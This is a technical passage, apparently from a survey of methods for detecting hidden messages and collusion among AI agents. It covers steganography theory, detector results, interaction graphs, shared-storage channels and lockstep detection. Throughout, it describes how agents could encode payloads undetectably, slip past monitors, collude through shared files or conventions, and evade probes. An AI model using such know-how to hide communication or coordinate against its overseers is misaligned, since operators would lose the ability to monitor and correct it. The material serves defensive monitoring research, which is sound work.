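The score depends on which model computes it and what context that model receives. A reply that looks odd by itself may be a normal answer to the question, so the context should include the question.

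Unlike entropy, perplexity requires a language model to process every word in context, so it is a borderline case of monitoring without reading. Instructions hidden in the text are less of a risk than with a model that writes a verdict, because the scoring model doesn't write anything. A sender can still manipulate the score, for instance by using an odd word early so that it is less surprising later.

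### What the Kolmogorov bound requires

The inequality by Shportko, mentioned earlier as a reason to use compression, can be written as

K(stegotext) ≥ K(covertext) + K(payload) − O(log n)

K is the length of the shortest program that prints a text, so K(payload) is about 256 bits for a random 256-bit key but almost nothing for 256 zeros. The last term allows for the length of the two texts. If each has 4,000 characters, log₂ n is about 16, and the allowance is an unknown multiple of that. The bound therefore implies nothing about a one-bit cue between a code writer and a reviewer.

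The proof assumes that a short program can recover both the payload and the covertext from the stegotext. Any program that prints the stegotext then needs only a little extra code to print the other two, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that prints both. If the payload is unrelated to the covertext, the length of that shortest program is roughly the sum of the lengths of the shortest programs for each.

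The receiver can extract the payload by design, but recovering the covertext requires much more than a stegotext with the same meaning. For example, nobody can tell from "The big test will begin after a fast check" whether the original said "big" or "large". Shportko defines equal meaning through a shared description from which a short program can rebuild either text, then assumes that the stegotext reveals this description, which doesn't follow from the definition. The bound holds when the original wording can be recovered, but not for every paraphrase.

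No program can calculate K for every text. If one could, a second program could use it to search all possible texts in order and print the first with a K above a billion bits. Together the two programs would be far shorter than a billion bits (if not, a larger number would do), yet they would print a text that no program that short can print. A compressor can only give an upper limit on K. For example, a compressor would barely shrink the first million digits of π below the space that random digits need, although a short program can print them.

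### The Binoculars test

Shportko uses perplexity as a substitute for K, because a good language model can compress text well. Raw perplexity also depends on the subject, so he used Binoculars, a method originally designed to recognise machine-written text:

score = log(perplexity) / log(cross-perplexity)

Cross-perplexity measures how unlikely one model's predictions are under a closely related model at the same points in the text. An unusual subject tends to raise both perplexity and cross-perplexity, so their ratio stays roughly the same.

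In the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote each sentence from the novel *The Three-Body Problem* to suggest one of eight colours. In Shportko's example, "months of effort" becomes "months of bloodshed and effort" to suggest red. Each sentence carries three bits, so a 256-bit key would take 86 sentences. A separate model identified the right colour for 95.7% of sentences.

Shportko scored 300 encoded texts of one to six sentences, then had a model paraphrase them and scored the results:

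| Text | Mean score | Standard deviation | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 1.649 | 1.230 | 14.6 |
| Paraphrased | 1.338 | 0.728 | 5.6 |

A paired t-test divides the average difference within pairs by its standard error. Here t was 5.11, and a value that large would occur less than once in a million experiments if paraphrasing made no difference on average.

This doesn't mean that a monitor could recognise an encoded message. The score fell in only 63.3% of pairs, and a monitor would have one text rather than a pair. The value of t also grows with the number of pairs. With 30 pairs and the same averages and spread, it would have been 1.6, which is not statistically significant, even though each message would have been no harder to recognise. If the scores were normally distributed, the means and standard deviations above would give an AUROC of about 0.59. This is only a rough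 guide, because a score of 14.6 shows that the distribution isn't normal.

Another problem with the comparison with paraphrases is that paraphrasing may lower the score even when there is no payload, because language models tend to replace unusual phrases with common ones. Testing this would require paraphrases of the original sentences as a control. The paraphrased texts also still carried some of the payload, since the colour was readable in 54.8% of sentences, against 12.5% by chance.

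The colour scheme is also inefficient. Three bits spread over a 20-token sentence come to 0.15 bits per token, but a word like "bloodshed" probably adds much more surprise than that. A more efficient scheme could carry the same three bits with a smaller change in the score.

### Cachin's definition of security

In 1998, the cryptographer Christian Cachin defined the security of a hidden message by comparing probability distributions. Ryabko and Ryabko (2008), in *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems*, give his condition for perfect security: texts with and without hidden information have the same distribution. The usual measure of the difference is relative entropy, which *Shifting-Merging* (2025) writes in this direction:

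D = Σ P_S(x) · log₂(P_S(x) / P_C(x))

P_S(x) is the probability that the sender of hidden messages writes text x, and P_C(x) is the probability that an honest writer does. Suppose honest agents write "big" 90% of the time and "large" 10%, while a colluding agent uses each half the time because its payload is encrypted. Then

D = 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.1) = 0.74 bits

Ten such choices in one message provide about 7.4 bits of evidence, which typically means odds of about 165 to 1 in favour of a hidden message. If honest agents also use each word half the time, D is zero and the choices provide no evidence.

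When D is zero, any test of the text, whether perplexity, a trained classifier or a human reader, flags the same share of stegotexts as of honest texts, so its AUROC is 0.5. A weaker definition requires only that no program can tell the two apart in a realistic amount of time. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) lists several schemes for language models that provably leave the distribution unchanged. In *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026), trained classifiers did no better than guessing at detecting one of them.

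Perfectly secure hidden messages can be large. Ryabko and Ryabko proved that, for sources with limited memory, such messages can carry a number of bits per symbol arbitrarily close to the source's entropy. If a language model's output averages one bit of entropy per token, a 256-token reply could in principle hide a 256-bit key.

They also proved that some sources are too complex for any reasonably simple system to achieve this, and thought human language was probably one such source. Text from a language model is easier for a sender to use because the model calculates the probability of each possible next token.

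### Longer without being conspicuous

Shportko's bound and Cachin's definition are compatible because they compare a stegotext with different things. Under Shportko's bound, a payload makes a stegotext more complex than its own covertext. Cachin's definition compares the stegotext with everything an honest writer might have written, so it allows texts with payloads that nobody can tell apart from honest ones.

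A long report might have 256 places where either "big" or "large" would fit. If an honest agent chooses between them at random, describing its choices takes about 256 bits. It takes about the same number if a colluding agent uses an encrypted key to make the choices. The stegotext is about 256 bits more complex than a covertext that uses "big" every time, as the bound requires, but so is nearly every honest report. A monitor could notice the extra complexity only if it had that covertext, or if honest agents almost always wrote "big".

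A monitor can remove most of this honest variation if it knows the random seed, as in the check by Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues described earlier. But if the model itself has learned to hide messages, repeating the request on a trusted server will reproduce the stegotext, so the output will pass the check.

### Detection results

Many practical schemes don't achieve perfect security, so text tests can still catch some of them. Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, tested a detector on replies from two 7-billion-parameter models. It combined 17 features, 15 of which came from the token probabilities that two other small models assigned to the text. The researchers prepared 104 replies in four versions each and set the detector to flag about 1% of clean replies:

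| Version of the reply | Payload | AUROC against clean replies | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted token choices | 1 bit per token | 0.986 | 51 of 104 |
| Synonyms | 1 to 4 bits in total | 0.725 | 1 of 104 |
| Invisible characters | 8 bits in total | 1.000 | 104 of 104 |
| Clean | none | – | 1 of 104 |

A separate scanner caught the invisible characters, which are easy to find because they have no normal use in such text. At this setting, the detector did no better than chance on synonym messages, flagging as many of them as clean replies. Each synonym message carried so little data that sending a key would take at least 64 of them. A long reply with restricted token choices could carry most or all of a key.

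If one reply in a thousand used restricted token choices, only about one alarm in 20 would be real. The estimated false positive rate is also unreliable, because it is based on one false alarm among 104 clean replies.

A more sensitive setting flagged 35 of the 104 clean replies. A program that rewrote only the flagged replies destroyed 72 of the synonym messages. Rewriting every reply destroyed 103.

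These conditions favoured the detector. Each reply answered one of 20 prompts, and the test set included a clean version of each stegotext for comparison. An agent's real messages vary much more. In Revankar and colleagues' test on more varied replies, perplexity was barely better than chance, although the encodings also differed.

Someone who can retrain a model has more ways to avoid such tests. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) proves that a model can encode large payloads while its perplexity stays within the range that ordinary fine-tuning produces. In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) found that probes of internal activity could expose five such models. The probes failed after the models were further trained to evade them, but worked again on specially restricted prompts.

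If the hidden message is already known, a monitor can search for it directly. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash to hide known messages in 7,200 replies. In 706 of them, a program found the message in patterns that the instructions hadn't specified. In one pattern, words with an even number of letters stood for 0 and words with an odd number for 1, so words of 4, 3, 5, 3, 4, 4, 3 and 5 letters spelled 01110011, the code for "s". Gemini wrote 675 of the 706 replies. The same searches found nothing in 1,500 texts paired with unrelated messages.

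An operator could run a similar search for its own passwords and keys. The search would find only the patterns that someone had included, and each extra pattern or short secret would raise the risk of accidental matches. Asking another model to decode the text is no substitute, because the models in the experiment failed to recover 168 messages that the program could verify.

Research on detecting hidden messages lags behind research on hiding them. Yan and colleagues counted 148 hiding methods and 60 detection methods, and found only five detectors suited to large language models. Most evaluations use film reviews, tweets and news, so it is hard to predict how the detectors would perform on agents' work updates or tool calls.

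### What the receiver gains from the text

Cachin's definition needs a reference distribution of honest text, which may not exist for agents. To collect honest samples, the operator would already have to know which messages contain no hidden information. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) instead defines steganography by what a text allows its receiver to do.

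Their method gives the same text to the suspected receiver and to a "sentinel", a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Both attempt a task with and without the text. The steganographic gap is

gap = receiver's gain − sentinel's gain

normalised gap = gap / receiver's gain

For the code writer whose comments secretly tell a reviewer which changes to approve unchecked, the test could be to guess which changes contain a fault the writer knows about. Suppose the reviewer and the sentinel are each right 50% of the time without the comments, but with them the reviewer is right 90% of the time and the sentinel 55%. Their gains are 40 and 5 percentage points, so the gap is 35 points and the normalised gap is 35/40, or about 0.88.

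The gap depends on how useful the hidden information is, so even a one-bit cue too small to affect size or entropy can produce a large gap. The method can also reveal perfectly secure steganography, because it uses the receiver's decisions as well as the text.

Anwar and colleagues trained a model to track the state of a coin while writing "Sun" or "East" for heads and "Moon" or "West" for tails. The normalised gap was 0.92 with a sentinel that could decode none of the code words, 0.29 with one that could decode "Sun" and "Moon", and about zero when the sentinel was the same model as the receiver.

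A positive gap may only mean that the sentinel is less capable than the receiver, so the sentinel has to be chosen carefully. When Tailor and colleagues gave three models the same 158 texts with messages hidden in the word lengths, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT 19 and Claude one. With Claude as the sentinel and Gemini as the receiver, the gap would be large even if Gemini could read the pattern without any secret agreement.

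The gap also depends on the task. Anwar and colleagues applied ROT13 to a model's reasoning about mathematics problems, which scrambled the words but left the numbers readable. The gap stayed near zero when the task was to find the answer, but rose sharply when the task was to tell whether the reasoning mentioned being in an evaluation.

A text can also convey something improper without producing a gap. In another experiment, a model learned to summarise loan applications in a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones, and then to decide from the summary. The sentinel could predict the decision from the tone just as accurately, so the signal wasn't steganographic by this definition.

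To use the method, an operator must be able to replay the text, test the responses safely and observe the effect within the test. A receiver that acts on the information only after the test would escape detection, and one that recognises the test could deliberately perform badly. Anwar and colleagues suggest screening with statistical tests that need few resources and running the comparison only on suspicious cases.

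The method is better suited to detecting collusion between agents on the operator's own platform than to detecting exfiltration, because the operator usually has no copy of the receiver to test when data goes to an outside server.

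## Who talks to whom: recipient patterns and interaction graphs

Even a perfectly hidden message has a sender and a recipient, so without examining the text, a monitor can detect when two agents exchange messages for the first time. To do this for a whole system, the monitor builds an interaction graph, whose nodes are agents, tools and services and whose edges are the messages between them.

The graph is directed, because a message from the planner to the worker differs from a message from the worker to the planner. Each edge has a weight, such as the number of messages or bytes sent along it, and each message keeps its timestamp. The weather task produces three nodes and four directed edges: a request and a reply between the planner and the worker, and a call and a result between the worker and the weather server.

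Message times limit which way information can have travelled. If an agent reads a customer database at 14:02 and contacts an unknown address at 14:03, it may have passed on customer data. If its only contact with the address was at 14:01, it can't have sent that data. A graph of the day's message totals is the same in both cases.

### Six new edges among 20 agents

Suppose a coordinator assigns work to 19 workers, which report only to it. It exchanges 100 messages a day with each. One day, four of the workers start to message each other. Each of the six pairs exchanges three messages, with at least one in each direction.

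| Measure | Definition | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | messages per day | 1,900 | 1,918 |
| Linked pairs | pairs of agents that exchange messages | 19 of 190 | 25 of 190 |
| First-time edges | linked pairs that the baseline lacks | 0 | 6 |
| Degree | number of an agent's contacts | 1 for every worker | 4 for each of the four |
| Reciprocity | share of directed edges with an edge in the opposite direction | 100% | 100% |
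| Clustering | share of pairs among an agent's contacts that are linked | 0 for every worker | 1 for each of the four |
| Betweenness centrality | share of pairs of other agents whose shortest connection runs through an agent | 100% for the coordinator | 96% for the coordinator |

Volume rises by less than 1%, which no threshold on message counts would catch, but clustering rises from 0 to 1, the largest possible change. At first, each worker's only contact is the coordinator, so it has no pairs of contacts and its clustering counts as 0. Afterwards, each worker has four contacts, the coordinator and the three other workers. These form six pairs, all linked, so its clustering is 6/6 = 1.

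Degree picks out the same four workers, but it would also rise from 1 to 4 for a worker that started using three new tools. That worker's clustering would stay at 0 as long as its contacts didn't communicate with each other. Reciprocity doesn't help here. It is more useful for finding an agent that keeps sending to another agent and never gets a reply. (For web services it says little, because nearly every request gets some response.)

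A monitor can also divide the graph into communities, groups that communicate more among themselves than with the rest. A common score for such a division is modularity:

Q = Σ [edges inside the group / all edges − (sum of the group's degrees / (2 × all edges))²]

The sum runs over all groups. With the four workers as one group and everyone else as the other, Q = 6/25 − (16/50)² + 15/25 − (34/50)², or about 0.28. No division of the original star gives a Q above 0.

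Both the number of the new edges and their arrangement are informative. If six of the 171 pairs of workers had started talking at random, the chance that those pairs would be four workers all talking to one another would be about one in 8 million. But an operator who tells four workers to check each other's results would produce the same graph.

### Rules on permitted edges

The simplest detector is a list of who may contact whom. In the example, a rule that workers may contact only the coordinator would flag each of the six pairs on its first message, without needing a baseline or threshold.

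*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to whole paths through a system. The program derives a graph of all allowed interactions from the system's configuration, then builds a second graph from the trace logs while the agents run. He and colleagues warn that treating every unexpected path as an attack would cause many false positives, so they have a language model propose likely attack paths, which security experts review.

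One of SentinelAgent's two case studies shows the limits of a list of permitted edges. In an email assistant, a classifier passes some incoming mail to a responder, which replies using an email-sending tool. An attacker writes an email that makes the responder send false information in the user's name. The attack follows the same path as a routine reply, so the list can't distinguish them. SentinelAgent detected the attack because it also examined the text of the email and the arguments of the tool call.

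The other case study used Magentic-One, a general-purpose agent system from Microsoft. A request that looked like an ordinary summarising task made one agent run code that stole data. The paper's attack paths end with a step from the code-execution tool to another tool, and none of the listed normal paths contains that step. A rule on edges could catch it if a log records what the code does after it starts.

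### Scoring unexpected edges

Many systems are too varied for a complete list. A monitor can then estimate how likely an agent is to contact each recipient, using both the agent's own history and the recipient's popularity:

P = (agent's earlier messages to the recipient + a × recipient's share of all traffic) / (agent's earlier messages + a)

The surprise of the edge is −log₂ P, as for tokens in a text. The constant a sets how much weight popularity gets.

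Suppose a worker has sent 990 messages, none of them to a maps server that receives 5% of all agents' messages or to a file-sharing site that receives one in a million. With a = 10, P is 0.0005 for the maps server and 0.00000001 for the file-sharing site, so the surprises are 11 and 27 bits. A message to either would create a first-time edge, but one to the file-sharing site would be far more unusual.

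The right value of a depends on the role. A research agent visits new sites all the time, so it needs a larger value than a weather worker. With a = 1,000, the surprise of the file-sharing site falls to 21 bits. An address that no agent has ever contacted has a share of zero, which would make its surprise infinite, so the monitor must also give such addresses a small minimum share.

This score works poorly when an agent sends stolen files through a popular service. If all the coding agents upload files to the same hosting site every day, an upload to a stranger's account there adds no unusual edge to the graph. Detecting it would require identifying the account as well as the site, which a network sensor can't do.

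### Learning to reconstruct normal graphs

A graph neural network can learn combinations of edges that nobody has written into a rule. Each node starts with a list of numbers describing features such as its role and message counts. In each layer, the network combines a node's numbers with those of its neighbours, so after two layers they also reflect the neighbours' neighbours. A decoder then rebuilds the graph from these numbers by estimating the probability of an edge between each pair of nodes. If the network was trained on normal graphs, it should rebuild normal edges well and unusual ones badly.

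Zhou, Wang and Yang (2025), in *GUARDIAN*, measure how badly the decoder rebuilds a node's edges. For one node, the error is

structural error = √ Σ (edge − predicted probability)²

where "edge" is 1 if the edge exists and 0 if not, and the sum runs over all other nodes. Suppose a decoder trained on the 20-agent star predicts a probability of 0.98 for each edge between the coordinator and a worker, and 0.01 for each pair of workers. After the six new edges appear, an ordinary worker has an error of 0.05 and each of the four has an error of 1.7.

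GUARDIAN has a second decoder that reconstructs the embedding of each agent's replies, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. It learns from earlier rounds of the same discussion, not from a separate baseline, and removes agents it flags as anomalous as it goes. An agent that behaves badly from the start can therefore influence what counts as normal.

### Detectors built for language-model agents

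Three other detectors combine a graph neural network with message text. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains on labelled attacks. XG-Guard, from *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), trains only on discussions without attackers. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also trains only on discussions without attackers, but it scores each message before the recipient acts on it. Its threshold is a robust z-score of 3, based on the reconstruction errors of harmless traffic.

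| Detector | Source | Data on the nodes | Data on the edges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelAgent | He and colleagues | roles, permissions, behaviour | message text, tool arguments, times | two case studies, no detection rates |
| G-Safeguard | Wang and colleagues | embeddings of an agent's replies | embeddings of the messages exchanged | with 65 agents, the share behaving wrongly after three rounds fell from 51% to 12% |
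| GUARDIAN | Zhou and colleagues | embedding of each reply | whether one agent received another's reply | detection rate of 67% to 95% |
| XG-Guard | Pan and colleagues | embeddings of whole replies and single tokens | whether two agents are linked | AUROC of 0.87 to 0.996 |
| SAIGuard | Shi and colleagues | encoded role, memory, tools and incoming message | whether two agents are linked | precision of 98.4% and recall of 99.0% on one dataset |

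These results aren't comparable because the tests measure different things. GUARDIAN's detection rate is the share of rounds in which the agent it singled out was faulty, with more weight on early rounds. Most of its tests had four agents, so a random choice would be right 25% of the time if one was faulty. For G-Safeguard, the table gives the effect of the whole defence, which cuts suspected attackers' outgoing edges. Wang and colleagues trained it on groups of eight agents and applied it to groups of 20 to 80 without retraining.

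Shi and colleagues tested three of the five detectors under the same conditions, with four types of attack. On average, attacks succeeded 35% of the time without a defence, 17% with either G-Safeguard or XG-Guard, and 5% with SAIGuard. Pan and colleagues also tested DOMINANT, a general-purpose detector from 2019 that reconstructs graphs. Its AUROC ranged from 0.27 to 0.90 depending on the attack. At 0.27, which is worse than chance, the detector usually rated the attackers as more normal than the honest agents.

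Attackers were also far more common than they would be in practice. In SAIGuard's standard setting, three agents in eight were attackers. If the same share of messages was harmful, SAIGuard's precision and recall imply a false positive rate of about 1%. At that rate, if one message in a thousand were harmful, only about one alarm in 11 would be real.

### How much the structure contributes

All five detectors process message text, so their results aren't evidence that a monitor could find the attackers from the graph alone. In the tests of the four neural detectors, the researchers fixed who could talk to whom, for instance in a chain or a star, and then made some agents write or pass on false or harmful content. These attacks changed the message text but didn't add contacts, so a detector that received only the edges would have had almost no information for identifying the attackers.

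None of the four papers reports a test that used the graph without the text. GUARDIAN has a setting for the relative weight of text and structure in training, and Zhou and colleagues got the best results with 30% to 50% of the weight on text. But even with a weight of zero, the network would still receive the text as input.

Two experiments suggest, indirectly, that detection depended mostly on text. When Shi and colleagues removed the step that simulates how a message spreads through the graph, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) fell only from 98.7% to 96.0%. Pan and colleagues tested a simpler version of XG-Guard that used embeddings of whole replies but not of single tokens. For each type of attack, its AUROC differed by less than 0.004 between chains, trees, stars and random graphs. For attacks through tools, it was 0.907 with all four. If the structure had contributed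 much, the shape of the graph would probably have mattered more. The full version's results varied somewhat more with the shape.

XG-Guard's design may be part of the reason, because it reduces the influence of the graph. Mixing an agent's description with its neighbours' can make an attacker look like the honest agents around it, so Pan and colleagues add the agent's own text back in after the mixing step.

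*EAIR* (2026) describes a more direct comparison, though it tested an auditor that investigates problems rather than a detector that raises alarms. The auditor was an AI agent that looked for planted problems in records of company agents at work. It had a graph with summaries and labels, a bare graph of agents, tools and documents, or no graph. A language model that didn't know which version the auditor had used then reviewed the findings. It upheld every finding on the planted problems, of which 37 came from audits with the full graph, 35 from audits with the bare graph and 38 from audits without a graph. In that experiment, the graph didn't improve detection, but it made searching the records more efficient, since audits with the bare graph used 22% fewer input tokens than audits without one.

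Graph structure should matter more when collusion does create new contacts, as with the four workers in the example, but none of these experiments tested that.

### When the graph changes with every task

The 20-agent example assumes that the same agents work together every day. *A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) contrasts agent systems with conventional online services, which typically run stably for long periods. A planner may create five helpers for one task and 12 for the next, then delete them all. Every edge to a new helper is a first-time edge, so an alarm on such edges would go off constantly.

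One remedy is to record roles instead of individual agents. Four roles give only 16 directed combinations, such as "coder to reviewer", and a monitor can estimate how common each one is from a modest amount of traffic. Roles alone don't distinguish a coder's own reviewer from one working on another task, so the monitor can also record whether both agents belong to the same task. A message between agents on different tasks is then unusual even if its role combination is common.

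A monitor can also use measures that don't depend on which agents are present or how many there are. A coordinator with five helpers and one with 50 both form a star, in which each helper has a clustering coefficient of 0. If helpers in such systems normally don't talk to each other, a helper with a coefficient of 1 stands out even if none of the agents existed the day before.

As a third option, the monitor can generate a list of permitted edges for each task from the platform's log, if the log records who created each helper and for what purpose. This is hardest when an orchestrating agent chooses each step as it goes. He et al. note that simple path matching isn't enough in such systems, whereas any deviation is easy to locate when the agents run in a fixed order.

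Neural detectors can process new graphs, but there is little evidence that they work on systems whose graphs keep changing. *G-Safeguard* allows edges to change between rounds, and its tests covered new graph shapes and larger groups. Its claim that the detector would also work on continually changing graphs is an inference from these results.

### Communication through shared storage

Agents can also communicate without messaging each other. Suppose all 19 workers in the example already use the same file store, and the four leave notes for each other in a file there. The graph gains no edges, so every worker keeps the same degree and clustering stays at 0.

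The same problem arises with anything that several agents can write to and read from, such as a database, a shared calendar or a package repository. OpenAI's agents used a package repository for their message board in 2026. He et al. add the shared ledger in Magentic-One to their graph as a node, which shows which agents use the ledger but not which of them exchange information through it.

To find that out, the monitor needs a log of access to individual files or records. It can then draw an indirect edge from one agent to another whenever the second reads a file the first wrote. The log must include reads, which operators often leave out because there are so many. It must also go back far enough, since a note can go unread for days. He and colleagues similarly warn that a harmful entry in a shared ledger may have no visible effect until several rounds later.

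Indirect edges are easy to overproduce. If all 19 workers write to and read from a common activity log, that log alone links all 171 pairs of workers. Clustering is then 1 for everyone, with or without the secret file. The monitor can reduce this by giving each file a weight that shrinks with the number of its users:

weight per pair = 1 / (number of users − 1)

The activity log then adds 1/18 to each pair of workers, and the file that only four workers use adds 1/3 to each of the six pairs among them. The connections among these four are seven times as strong as those among the other workers (0.39 compared with 0.06). Many harmless files also have only four users, so the monitor would still need a baseline of how often new small groups form around a file.

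If the four agents write their notes into the activity log itself, the weights don't change. Counting who uses which file can't reveal this, so the monitor has to rely on the size, timing or content of the entries. It usually has even less to work with when the store is outside the organisation, because the monitor's own records show only that several agents contacted the same service.

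## Groups that act together: fraud-ring methods and collusion

Four workers who hide notes in a shared activity log don't show up in any count of who contacts whom. They may still be detectable because they act alike, for instance by opening the same rarely used files within minutes of each other. Social networks have used this kind of evidence against fake accounts for more than a decade. *Social Fingerprinting* (2017) reported that newer automated accounts could be told apart from genuine ones only when examined as a group.

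### Lockstep behaviour

Accounts or agents are in lockstep when they do the same things at nearly the same times. A Facebook user can "Like" a company's Page only once, so anyone who sells fake Likes needs many accounts. Accounts are hard to steal or fake, so sellers reuse the same ones for many Pages. Beutel, Xu and colleagues (2013), in *CopyCatch*, built a detector around this weakness. It flags a group of users if

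- the group has at least n members,
- all of them liked the same m or more Pages, and
- for each Page, all their Likes fall within a window of fixed length.

Each Page has its own window. With n = 4, m = 5 and a ten-minute window, the same rule would flag four agents that opened the same five files, if all four opened each file within ten minutes of one another. They could open the first file on Monday and the second on Thursday.

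Searching every possible group would take far too long, so CopyCatch starts from a guess and improves it by alternating between two steps. First it keeps the set of Pages fixed and shifts each time window to capture the most users. Then it keeps the windows fixed and swaps a Page for another if the new one captures all the same users and more. Neither step can make the result worse, so the search always converges, though it may not find the largest group. A looser version lets each user miss some of the Pages. At the time of publication, Facebook was running it on a graph of more than a billion users.

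*Spotting Suspicious Link Behavior with fBox* (2014) notes that the method still works when fraudsters also like legitimate Pages, because it ignores Likes outside the suspicious group. But someone has to choose n and m, and the method misses attacks below those sizes.

Facebook's SynchroTrap also covered actions that an account can repeat, such as uploading photos. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, count two actions as a match if they involve the same object, such as a Page or a network address, and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour. The similarity of two accounts is then

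similarity = matched actions / (actions of both accounts, counting each match once)

If two agents perform 40 actions each and 30 of them match, their similarity is 30 / (40 + 40 − 30) = 0.6. The program links similar accounts into groups and flags the large groups. In one month it found more than two million malicious accounts and 1,156 large campaigns. Security specialists inspected a random sample of the flagged accounts and agreed with more than 99% of the verdicts, but they didn't check unflagged accounts, so the number of malicious accounts the program missed is unknown.

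Cao and colleagues attribute the synchrony partly to money, because attackers rent a limited number of machines and their customers set deadlines. In one campaign, 450 accounts promoted diet pills from a handful of network addresses. Among AI agents, however, a shared address is almost no evidence of collusion, because an honest operator also runs hundreds of them from the same few machines. A monitor would have to look for agents that share something more specific, such as a file or an outside account.

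*Catching Worms, Trojan Horses and PUPs* (2016) applied lockstep detection to malware delivery. Its algorithm found 470 groups in under eight seconds, while the researchers' reconstruction of CopyCatch took ten minutes to find 139. They also tried dividing the graph into communities, but this method ignores when downloads happen, which made coordination hard to pinpoint.

### Dense blocks

In a table with agents as rows, destinations as columns and a mark for every contact, a lockstep group forms a block that is almost full. FRAUDAR, which Bryan Hooi and colleagues published in 2016, searches for such blocks without using times. It scores a set of agents and destinations by

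density = links inside the set / number of agents and destinations in the set

The program deletes whichever agent or destination has the fewest links, recalculates the density, and repeats until nothing remains. It then reports the densest set it encountered.

If six agents all use the same six files, their 36 links among 12 nodes give a density of 36/12 = 3. But ordinary use can produce nearly the same density. If all 100 agents in the system use the same three tools, the density is 300/103, or 2.9. FRAUDAR therefore gives links to popular destinations less weight, for example 1 / ln(number of users + 5). The six agents and their files then score 1.25, and the 100 agents and their tools score 0.63. The weight depends only on the destination, so colluders can't lower their own block's score by also contacting popular services.

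In a graph of Twitter followers, FRAUDAR found a dense block of more than 4,000 accounts, most of which had tweets showing that they used services that sell followers. Among AI agents, a dense block could just as well be a team assigned to one project.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, adapted a related search, the scan statistic, to language-model agents. It starts from a suspicion score for each agent and looks for the group C whose average stands out most from everyone else's:

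S(C) = (average of C − average of the rest) / √(1 / size of C + 1 / size of the rest)

Suppose five agents score 3.1, 2.9, 0.4, 0.2 and −0.1. The top agent alone gives S = 2.0, the top two give 3.1 and the top three give 2.3, so the program flags the top two. The search is fast because it checks only the highest scorers for each group size, and it doesn't need to know in advance how many agents are colluding. In simulated committees, it identified exactly the right agents, mostly because the scores came from a detector that recognised which agents had been instructed to collude. If the scores came from metadata, the quality of that metadata would limit the search's accuracy.

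### How often agents coincide by chance

Suppose two agents are each active in 60 of a day's 1,440 minutes. If they act independently and are equally likely to be active at any time, they should overlap in 60 × 60 / 1,440 = 2.5 minutes. Under the Poisson model, the chance of 15 or more overlaps is about 7 in 100 million. (If each agent has exactly 60 active minutes, the chance is about 4 in a billion.)

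A monitor with 1,000 agents has 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs to compare, so even rare coincidences turn up:

| Overlapping minutes | Chance for one pair | Expected pairs per day among 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 0.03% | 139 |
| 15 or more | 0.000007% | 0.035 |
| 16 or more | 0.000001% | 0.005 |

To keep the daily chance of a false alarm below 1%, the monitor can divide 1% by the number of pairs. Each pair's chance is then 2 in 100 million, which requires a threshold of 16.

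The assumption that agents are equally likely to be active at any time is a bigger problem than the number of pairs. If all the agents work only during the same eight hours, the expected overlap rises from 2.5 to 7.5 minutes, and the chance of 15 or more minutes rises to about 1%, which is roughly 5,000 pairs a day. A shared scheduler has an even larger effect. If it wakes two agents together for one minute every 24 minutes, each is active for 60 minutes a day and all 60 overlap.

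A monitor can check for a common timetable by comparing one agent's activity on Monday with the other's on Tuesday. Agents on the same schedule overlap as much on different days as on the same day, while agents that respond to each other overlap mainly on the same day. Agents that respond to the same server failure or to requests from the same user also overlap mainly on the same day, and the monitor needs the platform's log to recognise those cases. The comparison would also wrongly clear two colluding agents that had agreed on a timetable.

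### What collusion has to leave behind

Colluding agents don't always need to communicate in secret. Ghanem's main example is a procurement platform where supplier agents from competing firms secretly agree on who wins each round and at what price. Two of them, A and B, could do this in several ways:

| Means of coordination | Example | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Secret messages | A tells B its bid before each round | new contacts, extra traffic or hidden text |
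| Shared convention | A wins on odd dates and B on even ones | the pattern of winners |
| Open, truthful statements | A mentions its full order book when it wants B to win | statements that predict the winner |

Colluding agents need secret messages only if their plan depends on something, such as today's costs, that one agent knows but can't reveal in public and the other can't infer. Even then, a few bits may be enough. Ghanem's planned experiments use one to three bits per round.

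Agents can follow a convention without exchanging messages during the auctions. They may have agreed on it earlier or read it in a shared memory store, and a monitor whose records go back far enough might find that contact. Two copies of the same model could also arrive at the same obvious rule, such as taking turns, without any contact.

Open statements are the hardest to object to because each is true and has an ordinary purpose. In *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026), some agents used ordinary public discussion to find accomplices they hadn't known of, and monitors with a low false positive rate often missed this.

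### Testing whether behaviour and outcomes are linked

Even if messages look normal, a monitor can test whether they are related to what happens afterwards. Ghanem proposes two such tests for platforms where several organisations run agents and none can inspect the others' models.

The permutation test checks whether it matters which agent is which. Suppose six agents each submit a proposal in every round and rank the other five proposals. Over 30 rounds, agent A puts B's proposal first 15 times. A program shuffles the names on the proposals within each round, counts again, and repeats this thousands of times. With five proposals to choose from, the shuffled counts average 6 and have a standard deviation of 2.2, so

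z = (actual count − average shuffled count) / standard deviation of shuffled counts = (15 − 6) / 2.2 = 4.1

Such a high value is very unlikely if the names make no difference, but they can make a difference for honest reasons. For example, B may write better proposals. The other reviewers should then favour B too, so a fairer test would shuffle the reviewers and check whether A ranks B higher than they do. Even a positive result doesn't prove collusion, since A and B might run the same model and A might rank B's proposals highly for that reason.

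The second test uses mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another:

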